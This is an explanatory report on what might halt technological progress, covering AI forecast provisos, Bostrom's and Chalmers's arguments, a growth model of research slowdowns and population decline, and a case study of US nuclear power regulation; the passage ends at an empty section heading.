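# What could halt technological progress: ordinary regulatory and economic obstacles compared with mass backlash, war and catastrophe

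## What it means to halt technological progress

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. Worldwide, this knowledge has tended to grow from generation to generation, although particular regions have stood still or gone backwards for long periods. Forecasts of future technology nearly always assume that the growth will continue, and careful forecasters state that their forecasts hold unless something extreme happens.

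The things that might interrupt technological progress fall loosely into two classes. Ordinary obstacles, such as licensing rules or scarce capital, work through normal politics and markets. Extreme interruptions, such as mass backlash, major war or global catastrophe, come from outside them and remove the will or capacity to develop technology. Most provisos about continued progress exclude extreme interruptions and barely address ordinary obstacles.

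### The proviso in forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to 2023, with 2,778 respondents that October. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, on the typical assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A second group answered a very similar question about every occupation, without that assumption, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

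In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raised the possibility that the proviso explains the gap of about 70 years: perhaps the researchers expected science to suffer a major disruption, and only the second question let the expectation show. A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have had to expect. The second group's answers reach 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so their figure for 2047 is probably somewhere around 15 to 20%. If both questions describe the same event, then

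P(event by 2047) ≥ P(event by 2047, given no disruption) × P(no disruption by 2047).

With 20% on the left and 50% as the first term on the right, the chance of undisturbed science until 2047 cannot exceed 40%. So the researchers would have had to put the chance of a major disruption within 24 years at 60% or more. That seems higher than most of them had in mind. The questions also differed in other ways, since the second group first had to think through particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The proviso probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

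Forecasters also differ in which obstacles they exclude. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate AI research, said in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that its dates now hold only if things go "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, though some members had assumed there would be none. The new condition excludes much more than the survey's. An ordinary licensing law would presumably not count as a major negative disruption of science, so the survey's respondents could allow for one. The AI Futures forecasts exclude it, along with anything else a government might do to slow progress. Forecasts that give the same year can therefore reflect different expectations about what will happen.

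The proviso also matters less for earlier dates, because there are fewer years for an interruption to occur before 2035 than before 2100. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the central estimates for human-level AI from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s, well before the survey's 2047.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

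The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known general, undated form of the claim that technology will keep advancing unless development stops. His Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

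Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Piles rise first where the sand is poured, but the whole box eventually fills if the pouring continues. On this view, funding decisions change the order and timing of new capabilities, but a neglected capability still arrives, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route take very little effort.

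The conjecture could be false in two ways even while research goes on, so it is more than the tautology that people will develop technology unless they stop developing it. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or some capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though they keep working on everything else.

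The second possibility bears directly on bans. If the conjecture is true, humanity cannot permanently give up an important capability by renouncing one technology and carrying on with the rest. Every such ban will either lapse or fail because another technology will supply the capability.

The conjecture has no time limit, so a delay of three centuries is consistent with it. It also covers only "important basic capabilities", a somewhat vague phrase. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* omits the phrase and covers all the capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which makes its claim stronger than Bostrom's and easier to refute.

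Bostrom does not say how little research would count as having "effectively" ceased. The sand comparison suggests that the threshold is low, since any steady trickle eventually fills the box. On that reading, a few active laboratories in a few countries might satisfy the condition, though progress would be much slower than today, and halting progress in Bostrom's sense would require stopping nearly everyone doing research.

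### Defeaters and speed bumps

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a similar condition in a narrower argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow within decades, and AI far beyond that within decades more. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that superintelligence would be bad and block the research.

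Chalmers counts only some of the things that could prevent superintelligence as defeaters. Others would count against the argument itself. If each generation of machines improved on the last by less and less until the gains stopped, the argument would be wrong, because the capacity for improvement would have run out without any defeater intervening. If everything that prevents superintelligence were a defeater, the conclusion would be the tautology that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

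Chalmers assumes that anyone who has a capacity, enough motivation to use it and reasonably favourable circumstances will use it. Two kinds of defeater could therefore halt progress. Motivational defeaters remove the motivation or create a contrary one. These include both disinclination and active prevention. Situational defeaters, such as disasters and resource shortages, make the circumstances unfavourable. Chalmers cannot rule out that a global war would stop technological progress entirely, but he thinks motivational defeaters are more likely, though he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first.

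The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources might be an unfavourable circumstance or might mean that the capacity never existed. Active prevention is also hard to classify, because it is a matter of motivation for a society that has decided it does not want the technology, but a circumstance for a researcher whose laboratory the police have closed. The means of prevention that Chalmers has in mind are "legal, financial, and military". Regulators and treasuries use the first two every day, so a clause that seems to be about extraordinary events also covers some very ordinary ones.

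The forecast also depends heavily on the clause. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that humanity might destroy itself first, through disease, environmental destruction or weapons. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers answered that perhaps it would and perhaps it wouldn't, and was content with the conditional conclusion. That is a fair answer to Prinz, but it leaves open how large the exception is, and a conditional forecast with a very large exception gives little idea of what will happen.

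Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) uses a milder term, "speed bumps", for four possible obstacles to AI: an end to Moore's law (the trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips), the exhaustion of the easiest discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination. The term suits the first two, which would make research slower or more expensive. But societal collapse could stall science altogether, and a lasting disinclination to build AI would mean that it never came.

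### Delay, field stop, halt and permanent end

This report distinguishes four outcomes. A delay means progress reaches the same point later. A field stop means one technology stops advancing while others continue. A halt means technological capability stops growing worldwide for decades or longer. A permanent end is a halt after which growth never resumes.

The word "progress" is neutral in all four, so a deadlier nerve gas counts as technological progress. Bostrom prefers "technological development" because "progress" implies that things are getting better, which growing capability does not guarantee.

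The threshold of "decades" is a judgement, and others would be defensible. A long threshold is useful because shorter interruptions can disappear from the record. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that Germany and Japan had returned to their prewar path of economic growth less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. Economic output is only a rough proxy for technology, and both countries could draw on knowledge that had survived at home and abroad. The episode was not a halt in technological progress because most of the world's knowledge survived.

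Bostrom makes a related distinction between local and global collapse, where collapse means the breakdown of the institutions and industry on which a complex society depends. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on from where the failed ones left off. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible global collapse that humanity survives but can never rebuild from. If that is right, technological progress could end permanently only through extinction or a worldwide refusal to pursue it that never lapses, and Bostrom also doubts that such a refusal would happen.

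Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can stop technology comes from failing to distinguish these outcomes. Katja Grace, the lead author of the survey of AI researchers, argues in *We can prevent progress* that societies hold technologies back all the time. Grace's examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. US regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Such cases refute the claim that nobody can prevent progress, if that claim is about particular technologies.

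None of them is a halt to technological progress, however. Medicine as a whole kept advancing during the decades when strep A vaccines did not. Grace allows that halting all technological progress may be impossible, but replies that slowing a technology down a lot would generally be enough. That may well be true for Grace's purpose, which is to reduce the danger from AI. A long delay would also falsify a forecast with a date attached, but it would not count against Bostrom's conjecture.

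### Five measures of an obstacle

Five things determine which of the four outcomes an obstacle would cause: how many technologies it affects; how many countries it covers; how long it lasts; whether it acts on will, incentive or capacity; and whether people can undo it.

To cause a halt, an obstacle has to be broad on the first three measures at once. A law against one technology in every country produces at most a field stop, while a law against all new technology in one country produces mostly leakage, the movement of blocked work to another country, firm or method. In Dafoe's account of competition, once one group adopts a technology that gives it a military or economic advantage, the others must eventually follow or lose resources to it. An obstacle that misses even one capable country may therefore be much weaker than one that misses none. Competition is a strong pressure, but countries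 can resist it. Grace gives the example of human cloning and genetic modification, which many countries have barely pursued, with no explicit agreement among them, even though Grace thinks the technology would make them more competitive.

The fourth measure is whether an obstacle acts on will, incentive or capacity. Will is whether people want a technology, incentive is whether developing it pays, and capacity is whether they are able to develop it. Chalmers's motivational defeaters act mainly on will and the situational ones mainly on capacity. Incentive lies between will and capacity. A firm facing ten years of licensing may still want the product and have the engineers to build it, but drop the project because it would no longer be profitable. Will and incentive can return quickly, with a new government or a higher price. Capacity usually takes longer, because it requires rebuilding factories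 and training people. If incentive is absent for long enough, capacity is lost too, as specialists retire and suppliers close.

The usual candidates compare roughly like this:

| Obstacle | Technologies | Countries | Duration | Acts on | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or safety rule | Usually one field | One country or bloc | Years to decades | Incentive | Yes, by repeal, though skills may have gone |
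| Scarce capital | Costly fields most | Often many | Usually years | Incentive | Yes, when investors return |
| Mass backlash | Usually one field | Uneven | As long as the feeling, or longer once it is law | Will, then incentive | Yes, if opinion and law both change |
| Worldwide ban | One field, in principle all | All, if it holds | As long as states enforce it | Will and incentive | Yes, and a single defecting state may be enough |
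| Major war | Many, in both directions | Combatants and their trading partners | Years, plus recovery | Capacity, will and incentive | Mostly, if industry and knowledge survive somewhere |
| Global catastrophe | Nearly all | Nearly all | Decades to forever | Capacity | Only if enough people and knowledge survive |

Only the last row describes something inherently broad on all of the first three measures. A worldwide ban could in theory be as broad, if it covered all technology and every state complied.

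The table also shows that a routine-looking obstacle can bring a whole field close to a stop in one country while progress in general continues. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* recounts how safety rules for nuclear power stations in the United States tightened until new plants became uneconomical, while other industries kept growth and innovation going.

A world war can speed up some technologies, even though it destroys people, factories and universities on a huge scale and so seems like an event that a proviso about halted progress should exclude. Between 1939 and 1945, governments poured money and talent into radar, penicillin and nuclear fission, and those fields probably moved faster than they would have in peacetime. War can reduce the capacity to invent while increasing the will to do so, and the net effect depends on how much of the capacity is left.

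A dramatic obstacle does not necessarily stop more than an ordinary one. Ordinary obstacles and extreme events also overlap, because a backlash usually works through regulation. An angry public seldom closes a laboratory itself, but it can press politicians to write licensing rules, withdraw funds or pass a ban, and the rules can remain in force long after the anger has faded. A forecaster who excludes backlash as an extreme event but allows for regulation as a normal one may therefore have both excluded and allowed for the same law.

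## How a growth model separates a slowdown from a halt

Economists who study long-run growth often use a simple equation for the production of new ideas. In this equation, an obstacle to research usually delays technology by a fixed number of years, even if the obstacle is large and permanent. Progress halts only if research stops for a very long time or shrinks every year indefinitely.

### The production of ideas

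The equation is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ, with φ < 1.

A is the level of technology as a single number, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is research input: the people, machines and money used to find new technology. δ is a constant that sets the scale. λ measures how much more is discovered when research input increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much in a year. If it is below 1, they find less than twice as much, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Better instruments and theories raise it, and the exhaustion of easy discoveries lowers it.

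Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ R^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ.

β measures how quickly each further percentage gain gets harder. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research input, and the bottom grows at βg. So in the long run

g = λ g_R / β.

Technology therefore grows at a steady rate only if research input also grows, however much research is already being done. With λ = 1, β = 3 and research input growing 4% a year, technology grows 1.33% a year and doubles about every 52 years. All the cases below start from this path.

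One rearrangement makes the cases easier to follow. Multiplying the original equation by βA^(β−1) gives

d(A^β)/dt = β δ R^λ.

With λ = 1, this means that A^β is a running total of all the research ever done, apart from a constant.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

The figure for β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which makes a rough estimate of the number of US researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of college-educated men. This number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) has been level or falling. Research productivity, defined as growth per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 41 and halves about every 13 years. Dividing its annual fall of about 5% by total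 factor productivity growth of about 1.5% gives a β of 3.4. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Charles Jones, 2022) uses a rounder 3 with λ = 1, or 2 with λ = 3/4.

Research productivity has fallen steeply across the whole economy. It should have stayed constant if new fields were opening fast enough to make up for old ones running dry. β does differ greatly between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it is 7.2 on one measure of corn yields but only 0.2 for computer chips, even though doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

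Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They tracked the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input have risen on average, while firms' average growth after controlling for patents has declined. If patents are the better measure of technical capability, a β of 3 is too high. It isn't obvious that they are, since a steady flow of patents could hide smaller and smaller advances, but the value of β is clearly uncertain.

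### A permanent drag on research

Suppose that a rule or a cost permanently leaves only a fraction f of the research that would otherwise have happened, and that the remainder goes on growing at g_R. Research input is then always where it would have been some years earlier, and technology eventually falls behind by the same number of years:

delay = ln(1/f) / g_R.

If research grows 4% a year, a permanent 20% cut to it delays progress by about 6 years, and a permanent 50% cut by about 17 years. The formula does not include β or λ, so the dispute about patents does not affect the delay.

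The delay builds up gradually. When research halves, growth drops at once from 1.33% to 0.67% a year. It then recovers to about 0.9% after 20 years and 1.2% after 50, because slower progress leaves more of the easier discoveries still to be made. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, but technology remains permanently about 21% below where it would have been.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the cut, even enormous cuts set technology back by a limited time. Losing 90% of all research delays it by 58 years, and losing 99% by 115. But the early decades after a 99% cut would look much like a halt, with technology advancing only about 2% in the first 50 years, compared with 95% without the cut. Bostrom's picture of sand that eventually fills the box is right about the very long run, but a large enough cut could still produce a halt by this report's definition, which only requires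 it to last decades.

### A complete stop of ten years

If all research everywhere stops for ten years, the eventual cost depends on the state of research when it restarts.

Suppose first that research resumes with the same number of researchers and the same budgets as on the day it stopped. Every later advance then comes ten years later than it would have without the stop. This might happen if universities close and nobody trains new scientists during the stop.

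Research might instead resume at the level it would have reached without the halt, with input 49% higher than when it stopped. That could happen if a moratorium closed laboratories while the population, the economy and the universities kept growing. Technology grows at 2% a year after the restart, because more people are working on problems that are no harder than before. Ten years of research are still missing from the running total, but the total doubles about every 17 years, so the missing research becomes a smaller share of it. Two decades after the restart, technology is 4 years behind, and after four decades it is less than 2 years behind.

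A stop does lasting damage mainly by interrupting the growth of research capacity, because people can later make the discoveries they would have made during the stop.

### A one-time loss of knowledge

If half of technology disappears overnight (A falls by half) while research input survives and keeps growing, technology returns to its level of 52 years earlier. But with β = 3, growth jumps to eight times its normal rate, or nearly 11% a year, because the next discoveries are much easier to make. Technology regains its old level in about 16 years, and after 50 years it is only about 3 years behind where it would have been without the loss.

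The loss fades because recent research makes up so much of the running total. When research has grown 4% a year for a long time, half of all the research ever done falls within about the last 17 years. A world with today's research input could therefore repeat all of it in about another 17 years.

This is surely too optimistic for large losses. The estimate of β comes from decades in which technology advanced, and nobody has tested whether it holds when technology is lost. More importantly, research input R would probably fall along with A, because a war could kill scientists, and after a collapse most people might have to grow food. If research input also fell by half and then resumed its growth, the effect of the lost knowledge would fade, but the 17-year delay from a permanent drag would remain.

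### Research that shrinks for ever

If the amount of research stays constant, technology still advances without limit, but ever more slowly. The next doubling takes 175 years and the one after that 1,400. A regulatory ratchet, the tendency of governments to add rules more easily than they remove them, could in principle hold research constant, but it would need to remove about another 4% of the remaining research every year, in every country that does research.

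If research input shrinks for ever, technology has a ceiling. Let R fall at a constant rate η, so that R = R₀e^(−ηt). Adding up all future research gives

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (β g₀ / λη)(1 − e^(−ληt)),

where A₀ and g₀ are the present level and growth rate of technology. As t increases, the last bracket approaches 1, which leaves

(A_max/A₀)^β = 1 + β g₀ / (λη).

With β = 3, λ = 1, g₀ = 1.33% and η = 1%, the right-hand side is 5. The cube root of 5 is 1.71, so technology levels off at about 1.7 times its present level. The running total of past research equals 25 years' work at today's rate, and all future research adds only another 100 years' worth, however long it continues. On the old path, technology would have reached the same level in 40 years.

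The table shows how many years technology falls behind the undisturbed path in each case, counting from the start of the disturbance.

| Disturbance | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of research lost for good | 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 50% of research lost for good | 5 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| Ten-year stop, research resumes where it left off | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
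| Ten-year stop, research resumes where it would have been | 10 | 2 | Under 1 | 0 |
| Half of technology lost, research survives | 22 | 3 | Under 1 | 0 |
| Research shrinks 1% a year | 2 | 26 | 68 | No limit |

After ten years, shrinking research has done about as much damage as a permanent 20% cut, and far less than the loss of half of all technology. After a century, it has done by far the most damage. Growth has then fallen to about 0.14% a year, a tenth of its present rate, and technology will only ever improve by about another 12%.

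Jones derived this ceiling to show what a declining population could do to economic growth, and called the outcome the Empty Planet. People make discoveries, so if the population shrinks for ever, research eventually does too, whatever share of people become researchers. Progress could halt this way without regulation or disaster if couples keep having fewer than about two children on average. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used, women had on average 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy. The United Nations expects the first sustained fall in world population since the plague of the 1300s by the second half of this century, according to the MIT-based Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026).

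There would be a ceiling even if ideas were not getting harder to find. With β = 0, a constant number of researchers could sustain growth indefinitely, but if research shrank 1% a year, technology would stop at about 3.8 times its present level. It would approach the ceiling slowly, taking about 47 years to make half of the remaining rise with the figures above. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for a population falling 0.5% a year.

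A society could also wait too long to reverse the decline. In Jones's fuller model, where people choose how many children to have, policies that raise fertility restore permanent growth if adopted early. Once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because each extra person then adds very little to existing knowledge. This result depends on the calibration and on parents not wanting more children for other reasons.

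Jones does not offer the Empty Planet as a forecast, and it requires population to shrink for ever, which is a very demanding condition. Groups with high fertility could come to make up most of the population, as Jones notes, or medicine could almost eliminate death. A rising share of people working in research could also postpone the fall in research input for decades after population peaks. But the model leaves out the loss of old knowledge. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, technology would go backwards instead of levelling off. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years.

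Some recent evidence seems to contradict the link between fewer people and slower progress. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) find faster productivity growth and more patents for labour-saving technology in places with lower birth rates. They argue that a scarcity of young workers pushes firms to invent and adopt machines. But a country with few births can use ideas from the rest of the world, and a shrinking world would have no outside source of ideas. The finding is therefore better evidence about how countries adapt to ageing than about whether a worldwide population decline would stop progress. It does suggest that a shrinking workforce would make people try harder to automate work, possibly including research.

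### What a single stock of technology hides

Since A is one number for all technology, the model cannot represent a halt in just one field. If a government bans one kind of research and the scientists move to another field, R is unchanged and the equation shows no loss, even though the banned technology has stopped advancing. If the scientists leave research altogether, the equation shows only a small drag. Neither result reflects the particular importance of the banned research. A ban on improving computer chips, for example, would slow many other fields that depend on them, and would probably reduce progress by far more than the chip designers' share of all research.

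The worked cases also treat research input as independent of technology, but a richer society can afford more research. If research spending rises in proportion to A, one of the three units of β cancels out and the effective β is 2. The world would then recover more slowly from a loss of knowledge. After losing half of its technology, it would grow at four times the normal rate instead of eight. Long-run growth would also be faster for any given rate of population growth.

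### How automated research would change the ceiling

The link between technology and research input becomes much stronger if machines can do research. AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, and several recent papers model what would happen if that went much further.

If machines could do every research task, the ceiling would disappear, provided that machine research did not shrink forever. Even a constant amount of it would raise technology without limit, though more and more slowly. Growth would be faster if better technology also meant more or better machine researchers. Suppose that λ = 1 and machine research input rises in proportion to A^m. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−β), so growth speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if m is smaller.

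This comparison is central to the debate about runaway growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving AI would take off, partly because research productivity falls in nearly every field. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than 1 in the 2000s. Falling research productivity means β is above zero, but whether growth explodes also depends on m. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition for an economy with many research sectors. Growth explodes if the combined feedback from technology and higher output outweighs diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors is enough to make growth explode within six years. Thorstad's argument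 has much less force against the more modest claim that machines could remove the ceiling, which does not require m to be above zero.

The more serious difficulty is that people may remain essential to some part of research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links, because unlimited output on every other task cannot make up for too little on these. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices extremely fast while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If a fixed share of research tasks always needs people, research input must eventually shrink with the population, and the ceiling returns at a higher level.

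In a later version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti find that automating 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity raises output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With their σ of 0.3, the factor is about 3.6. By a rough calculation, if research input rose by that much and then shrank 1% a year, technology would top out at about 2.5 times its present level instead of 1.7. The factor would be larger if people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, but even a hundredfold rise in research input would lift the ceiling only to about 7.4 times the present level. So if the population shrinks for ever, automating nearly all of research would achieve far less than automating all of it.

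Machines also need factories and electricity, so a shrinking population that could not maintain its chip plants would eventually lose its machine researchers too. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone may not transform growth, but that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Permanently removing the ceiling probably requires some automation of both research and production.

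Automation would also shorten the delays from ordinary obstacles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if AI research effort matched human effort and the trends of the time continued, AI effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. While growth continued at that rate, a permanent 50% cut in research would delay progress by less than three months instead of 17 years.

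It may take a long time to tell from economic growth whether the ceiling still applies. Jones and Tonetti simulate futures with full and incomplete automation, both with population growing 1% a year. If machines improve at their historical pace, full automation eventually leads to explosive growth, while leaving 3% of tasks to people eventually brings growth down towards 0.5% a year. Yet the two paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as computers have, growth would pass 6% by 2030, but that simulation starts at 4.2%, about twice the long-run US rate.

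## How regulation slows or stops a technology

Regulation often makes each project slower and more expensive, but it seldom forbids a technology outright. In the growth model, a permanent loss of research only delays progress, but a single field can nearly stop if the rules keep tightening until nobody can make money from it. Firms then leave and take their skills with them. The best-documented example is nuclear power station construction in the United States.

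### From local protest to federal rules

In the early 1960s, local protesters defeated a plan for a nuclear power station at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, traces the national anti-nuclear movement to local campaigns like this one, which gave rise to organisations such as Friends of the Earth. The movement never persuaded the United States to give up nuclear power, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

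Safety rules had a much larger effect. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor from 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened them throughout the 1970s. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much after inflation. Utilities cancelled many plants. For 35 years after 1978, nobody in the United States began building a reactor that went on to produce power. The existing reactors kept running and still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

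Heninger is unsure why the rules on nuclear power became so strict. Activists may have used them to price it out of the market, or the regulator may have had no reason to care whether anyone built reactors.

### How the rules raised costs

*Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), a study from the US think tank IFP, describes how growing regulation increased the work of building a nuclear plant. The number of regulatory guides, which set out acceptable ways to design and build a plant, rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, add fire barriers and shield equipment from flying fragments. By an industry estimate, these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

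Proving that a plant met the rules was also expensive. At Diablo Canyon in California, the builders recorded the type of wire in every safety-related circuit, the reel it came from and the names of the crew who installed it. Nuclear-grade concrete uses the same reinforcing steel as ordinary concrete, but quality control accounts for 23% of the concrete's cost. Some nuclear-grade components cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones.

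Approval and construction also took longer. The quickest projects took four years in the late 1960s and eight in the mid-1970s, partly because a court ruled in 1971 that every plant needed an environmental review. Delay is especially costly for nuclear power because construction makes up 60–80% of the cost of its electricity, and the owner pays interest long before the plant earns any money. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends evenly over five years, interest adds about 22% to the cost by the time the plant opens. If the work takes 12 years, interest adds about 64%. The ninefold rise in US costs leaves out interest, so on these assumptions the full rise was about twelvefold.

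Changes to the rules during construction did even more damage. A utility could start building with only a basic safety analysis and an incomplete design. It applied for an operating licence when the plant was finished. New rules often applied to half-built plants. If a new rule required a pipe to pass through a beam already in place, engineers might have to cut the beam or redesign the piping while other crews waited. A large site could employ 5,000 people. In a 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites, each lost about 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work.

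Investors could no longer tell what a plant would cost, and had to allow for rules that did not exist yet. Contractors often worked on cost-plus terms, which paid them their costs plus a fee, so they had little reason to economise. In Washington State, the estimated cost of one group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The utility cancelled several of them in the 1980s and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

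Once orders ceased, suppliers stopped making nuclear-grade parts and experienced workers retired or moved to other industries, so the industry lost capacity as well as the incentive to build. The effects were obvious when construction resumed in 2013 at Vogtle in Georgia. Incorrectly placed reinforcing bars delayed the work by six months, and one contractor was unprepared for the difficulty of nuclear construction. The project cost more than twice its original estimate.

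The loss of experience also held back reactor technology. Most products get cheaper as firms make more of them, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that reactors did too until about 1970. When utilities built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to test small design changes and learn to build more cheaply. High costs then discouraged further orders. A rule that limits only the use of a technology can therefore also slow its development.

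### The regulatory ratchet

Rules accumulate partly because an accident or a new study can reveal a danger that calls for a new rule, but few comparable events show that an existing rule is unnecessary. Regulators also have lopsided incentives, as AI Impacts points out. They get blamed for approving something that goes wrong, but get little credit for approving something that goes well and hardly any blame for delaying something good.

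Public opposition can make it hard for a regulator to loosen a rule. Around 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to exempt slightly radioactive materials from its controls. The exemption covered materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem a year, compared with the roughly 620 that the average American receives from all sources. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. Five states banned the waste from their landfills, dozens of environmental groups sued, and the NRC shelved the policy.

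The economist Robin Hanson offered a broader explanation in June 2026 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that competition forces firms to adapt, while governments adapt slowly. Yet governments have great power over firms, and people tend to condemn firms' influence over governments as corruption. If Hanson is right, harmful rules can last a long time because there is little pressure to remove them.

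Regulation tends to ratchet up, but governments sometimes remove rules. In 1978 the US Congress voted to end federal control of air fares and routes, although it kept the safety rules for aircraft. More rules also do not necessarily mean that regulators have gone too far. Designers of nuclear plants had not considered earthquakes at all before the proposal to build one at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. Experts also thought a meltdown was extraordinarily unlikely until one happened at Three Mile Island. Some of the added cost paid for protection that the early plants should have had.

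### Rival explanations of the cost rise

Researchers still disagree about how much of the increase was due to regulation. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a standard US plant into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary site buildings, caused 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987, even though the reactor design stayed the same. Productivity on nuclear sites fell five to six times faster than in construction generally.

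They then examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Safety staff interfering with work on site accounted for roughly 30% of the increase in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Changes in design and engineering practice accounted for another 30%. Worsening site performance, from causes such as poor morale and missing tools, accounted for most of the rest.

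The 30% attributed to safety interference probably understates regulation's total effect, because safety rules also influenced the design changes and may have damaged morale. The period begins in 1976, after rules had already tightened rapidly for several years, and the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant. IFP cites a 1980 study that found regulation raised plant costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Regulation was probably the largest cause of the ninefold rise, but poor management and falling productivity also seem to have contributed a good deal.

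Some critics mainly blame the principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Jack Devanney, who wrote a book on the failure of nuclear power, argues that this principle inevitably pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its rivals. If reactors became cheaper, a regulator could decide that the owner can reasonably spend the savings on more safety. But every country has adopted the principle, including those that built reactors cheaply, so it cannot explain the US record by itself. How regulators apply it and how often they change the requirements must matter a lot.

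Reactors may also be expensive under any sensible rules. The US Navy has built over 500 reactor cores, with stable designs and experienced shipyards, and has often controlled costs well. But a 1961 naval study estimated that a nuclear-powered surface ship would cost about 1.5 times as much as an oil-fired one.

International comparisons suggest that the steep US increase in nuclear construction costs was avoidable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that costs rose much less in many of those countries and fell in some periods. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the figures exclude interest and that the French data have problems. Slower construction accrues more interest, so leaving it out probably understates the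 cost gap between the United States and countries that built quickly.

Competition from other power sources explains nuclear power's weak recovery better than it explains its original collapse. A lecturer in a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare course says that solar and wind became so cheap in the 2010s that they took nuclear power's place. Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, notes that US electricity from natural gas has more than tripled since 2000 while nuclear output has stayed flat, and attributes much of this to uneven federal regulation. Both developments came too late to explain why reactors became so expensive in the 1970s.

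### France, Germany and Italy

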